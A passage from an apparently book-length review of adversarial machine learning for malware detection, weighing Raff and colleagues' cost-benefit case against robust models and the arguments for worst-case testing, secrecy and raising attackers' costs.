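If attacks are rare and robust models are expensive, a company may do better to spend its money elsewhere. Edward Raff, who led the work on MalConv, makes this case with two co-authors. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust one whose accuracy is lower by z. A share p of all inputs are attacks. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model is right about attacked inputs as often as about any others. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

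(1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + z,

which simplifies to z = Ap. With an ordinary accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate.

Although the formula assumes a nearly perfect defence, it allows very little loss of accuracy. It allows even less for malware, because p is a share of all files and most files are benign. In the earlier example with 100 adversarial files in a million, p is 0.01%, so the robust model can make only 95 more errors per million files than the ordinary one.

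This result depends mostly on the assumption that adversarial and ordinary errors cost the same. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who obtains a fraudulent loan may do far more damage than a customer who fails to repay one. If an adversarial error costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the same calculation allows the robust model about 9,400 additional errors instead of 95. Nobody has good figures for the costs or the share of attacks, so the formula is more useful for identifying what a company needs to find out than for giving an answer.

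Training adds to the cost. If D is the additional cost of a robust model per prediction, the model pays for itself only when an error costs more than

D / (Ap − z).

If the robust model prevents 4,500 errors per million predictions and costs an extra $90,000 over those predictions, the expense is justified only if each error costs more than $20. If z is as large as Ap, the model prevents no errors on balance, so the expense isn't justified however much an error costs. Raff and colleagues say that robust training can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, far more than the eight to ten times given by Dyrmishi and colleagues.

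#### Which attacks they consider realistic

Raff and colleagues also rate how likely each attack is. They call evasion realistic for black-box and grey-box attackers but impractical for white-box attackers, since someone who knows everything about a company's systems probably has an easier way to do harm. In support, they cite a study in which attackers with incomplete knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. They consider poisoning unrealistic or impractical at every level of knowledge. These ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and the mislabelled files described in the previous section give some reason to doubt the poisoning rating.

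Their example of an easier way for malware is packing, which they say defeats all modern antivirus systems with little effort. This claim is too strong, since the effect of packing depends on the detector.

Many of the recommended measures don't involve changing the model's design. A company can require customers to register before submitting files, add rules that don't use machine learning, or retrain every few months so that attacks developed on an old version stop working. It can also have experts check a random sample of the model's verdicts to estimate the maximum share of malicious files that are adversarial. If none of 300 randomly chosen malicious files is adversarial, the true share is probably below 1%. But this only works if the experts can recognise adversarial files, which packing and drift make difficult.

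#### The exception for antivirus products

Raff and colleagues then apply their argument to eight published cases, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In several, a simpler measure would have been enough. For example, a Chinese tax office that lost $77 million to fraudsters who used faked faces could have required people to register in person.

They find robust models most useful after someone has stolen a company's data or model, or when a company has to deliver the model to customers who can take it apart. They give Cylance as an example of the second case, where they see hardly any alternative to a robust model because anyone could obtain the product and study it at home.

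Their title is therefore misleading as advice to an antivirus company. The argument applies to the average business, for which attacks on its model are one remote risk among many. A malware detector faces attackers trying to deceive it every day, and much of it may run on the attackers' own computers. Raff and colleagues want even other companies to include robustness in their long-term plans. Once a company has closed the easier routes, attacking the model may be the easiest one left.

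### Why defenders still test against the worst case

Apruzzese and colleagues found old tricks in real phishing pages that still worked, so the attackers had little reason to try harder. If a defence stops these tricks, attackers will look for others, and the defence may fail soon after its introduction.

The best-known warning comes from image recognition. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes attacks that defeated most of the defences accepted at a leading conference that year. Many of those defences had seemed strong because they made the gradient useless to the standard attacks, but they failed against slightly modified ones. The paper concludes that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones.

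In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) describe attacking Microsoft systems that have millions of users and to which they had full access. From this experience, they agree with Apruzzese and colleagues that simple attacks are more likely than optimised ones, and add that simple attacks are just as hard to stop. But they criticise tests that use a fixed set of attacks, because the attacker in such a test never learns.

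A defender might also rely on secrecy. Attackers do get weaker results when their knowledge is incomplete, but Skylight extracted Cylance's model from the product, and Google had itself published the one in Gmail. Kaspersky's experiment showed that an attacker doesn't need the model if the product reveals the model's features. If a secret leaks, Google can change the key that scrambles files for its classifier and retrain the model, but a company whose features become known may have to redesign its detector.

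*REPLICANT* gives a more practical reason for testing with full knowledge of the detector. Defenders who are hardening a detector already have complete access to it, and would be foolish not to use that access to find its weaknesses. The test doesn't have to imitate a typical criminal, because a detector that withstands an attacker who knows everything should also withstand less informed attackers who can make the same edits.

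#### Full knowledge with realistic edits

The two sides disagree less when they consider an attacker's knowledge and capability separately. A defender can reasonably assume that the attacker knows everything about the detector, because such information leaks. But even with that knowledge, an attacker can't change every byte of a program and keep it working. *REPLICANT* therefore assumes the strongest realistic attacker, who knows the whole detector but can make only edits that keep the malware working.

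*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) gives the attacker full knowledge and limits the size of the change to the feature vector, as image research does. It assumes that a suitable limit preserves the malware's function, but the formal theory gives no reason to expect this. The paper also describes gradient attacks as the most common in practice, although Apruzzese and colleagues had looked for a real-world case three years earlier and found none.

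Some of its other requirements are realistic, such as processing at least 1,000 files per second, but it accepts a loss of up to 5% in accuracy on ordinary files. If that means five percentage points, a loss that large would add 50,000 errors per million files, five times the number of malicious files in the earlier example.

Testing against a more powerful attacker doesn't guarantee a safer detector, and preparing for the wrong edits can leave a defender worse off than doing nothing. In the study of drift-adaptive detectors, training against pixel changes lowered ordinary detection without reliably protecting against altered programs.

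#### Raising the cost

A defence that stops only some attackers can also be worth having. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defences against attackers with limited knowledge deserve more credit, because such attackers are more common. Gmail's secret key would look useless in a test where the attacker has full knowledge, since anyone with the key and the model can attack as before. Google deployed it anyway, which was reasonable because most attackers have neither.

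Evtimov and colleagues take the same view and borrow the idea of a work factor from computer security, where the defender tries to make an attack take more effort than it is worth. Their own attacks seldom succeeded on the first try, even when they had complete knowledge of the system. They suggest that a service should stop answering someone who submits several suspicious inputs in a row. Gmail could do this, but an antivirus product on the attacker's own computer can't do it nearly as well, because the attacker can disconnect the computer, make all the failed attempts there, and send the victim only the file that worked.
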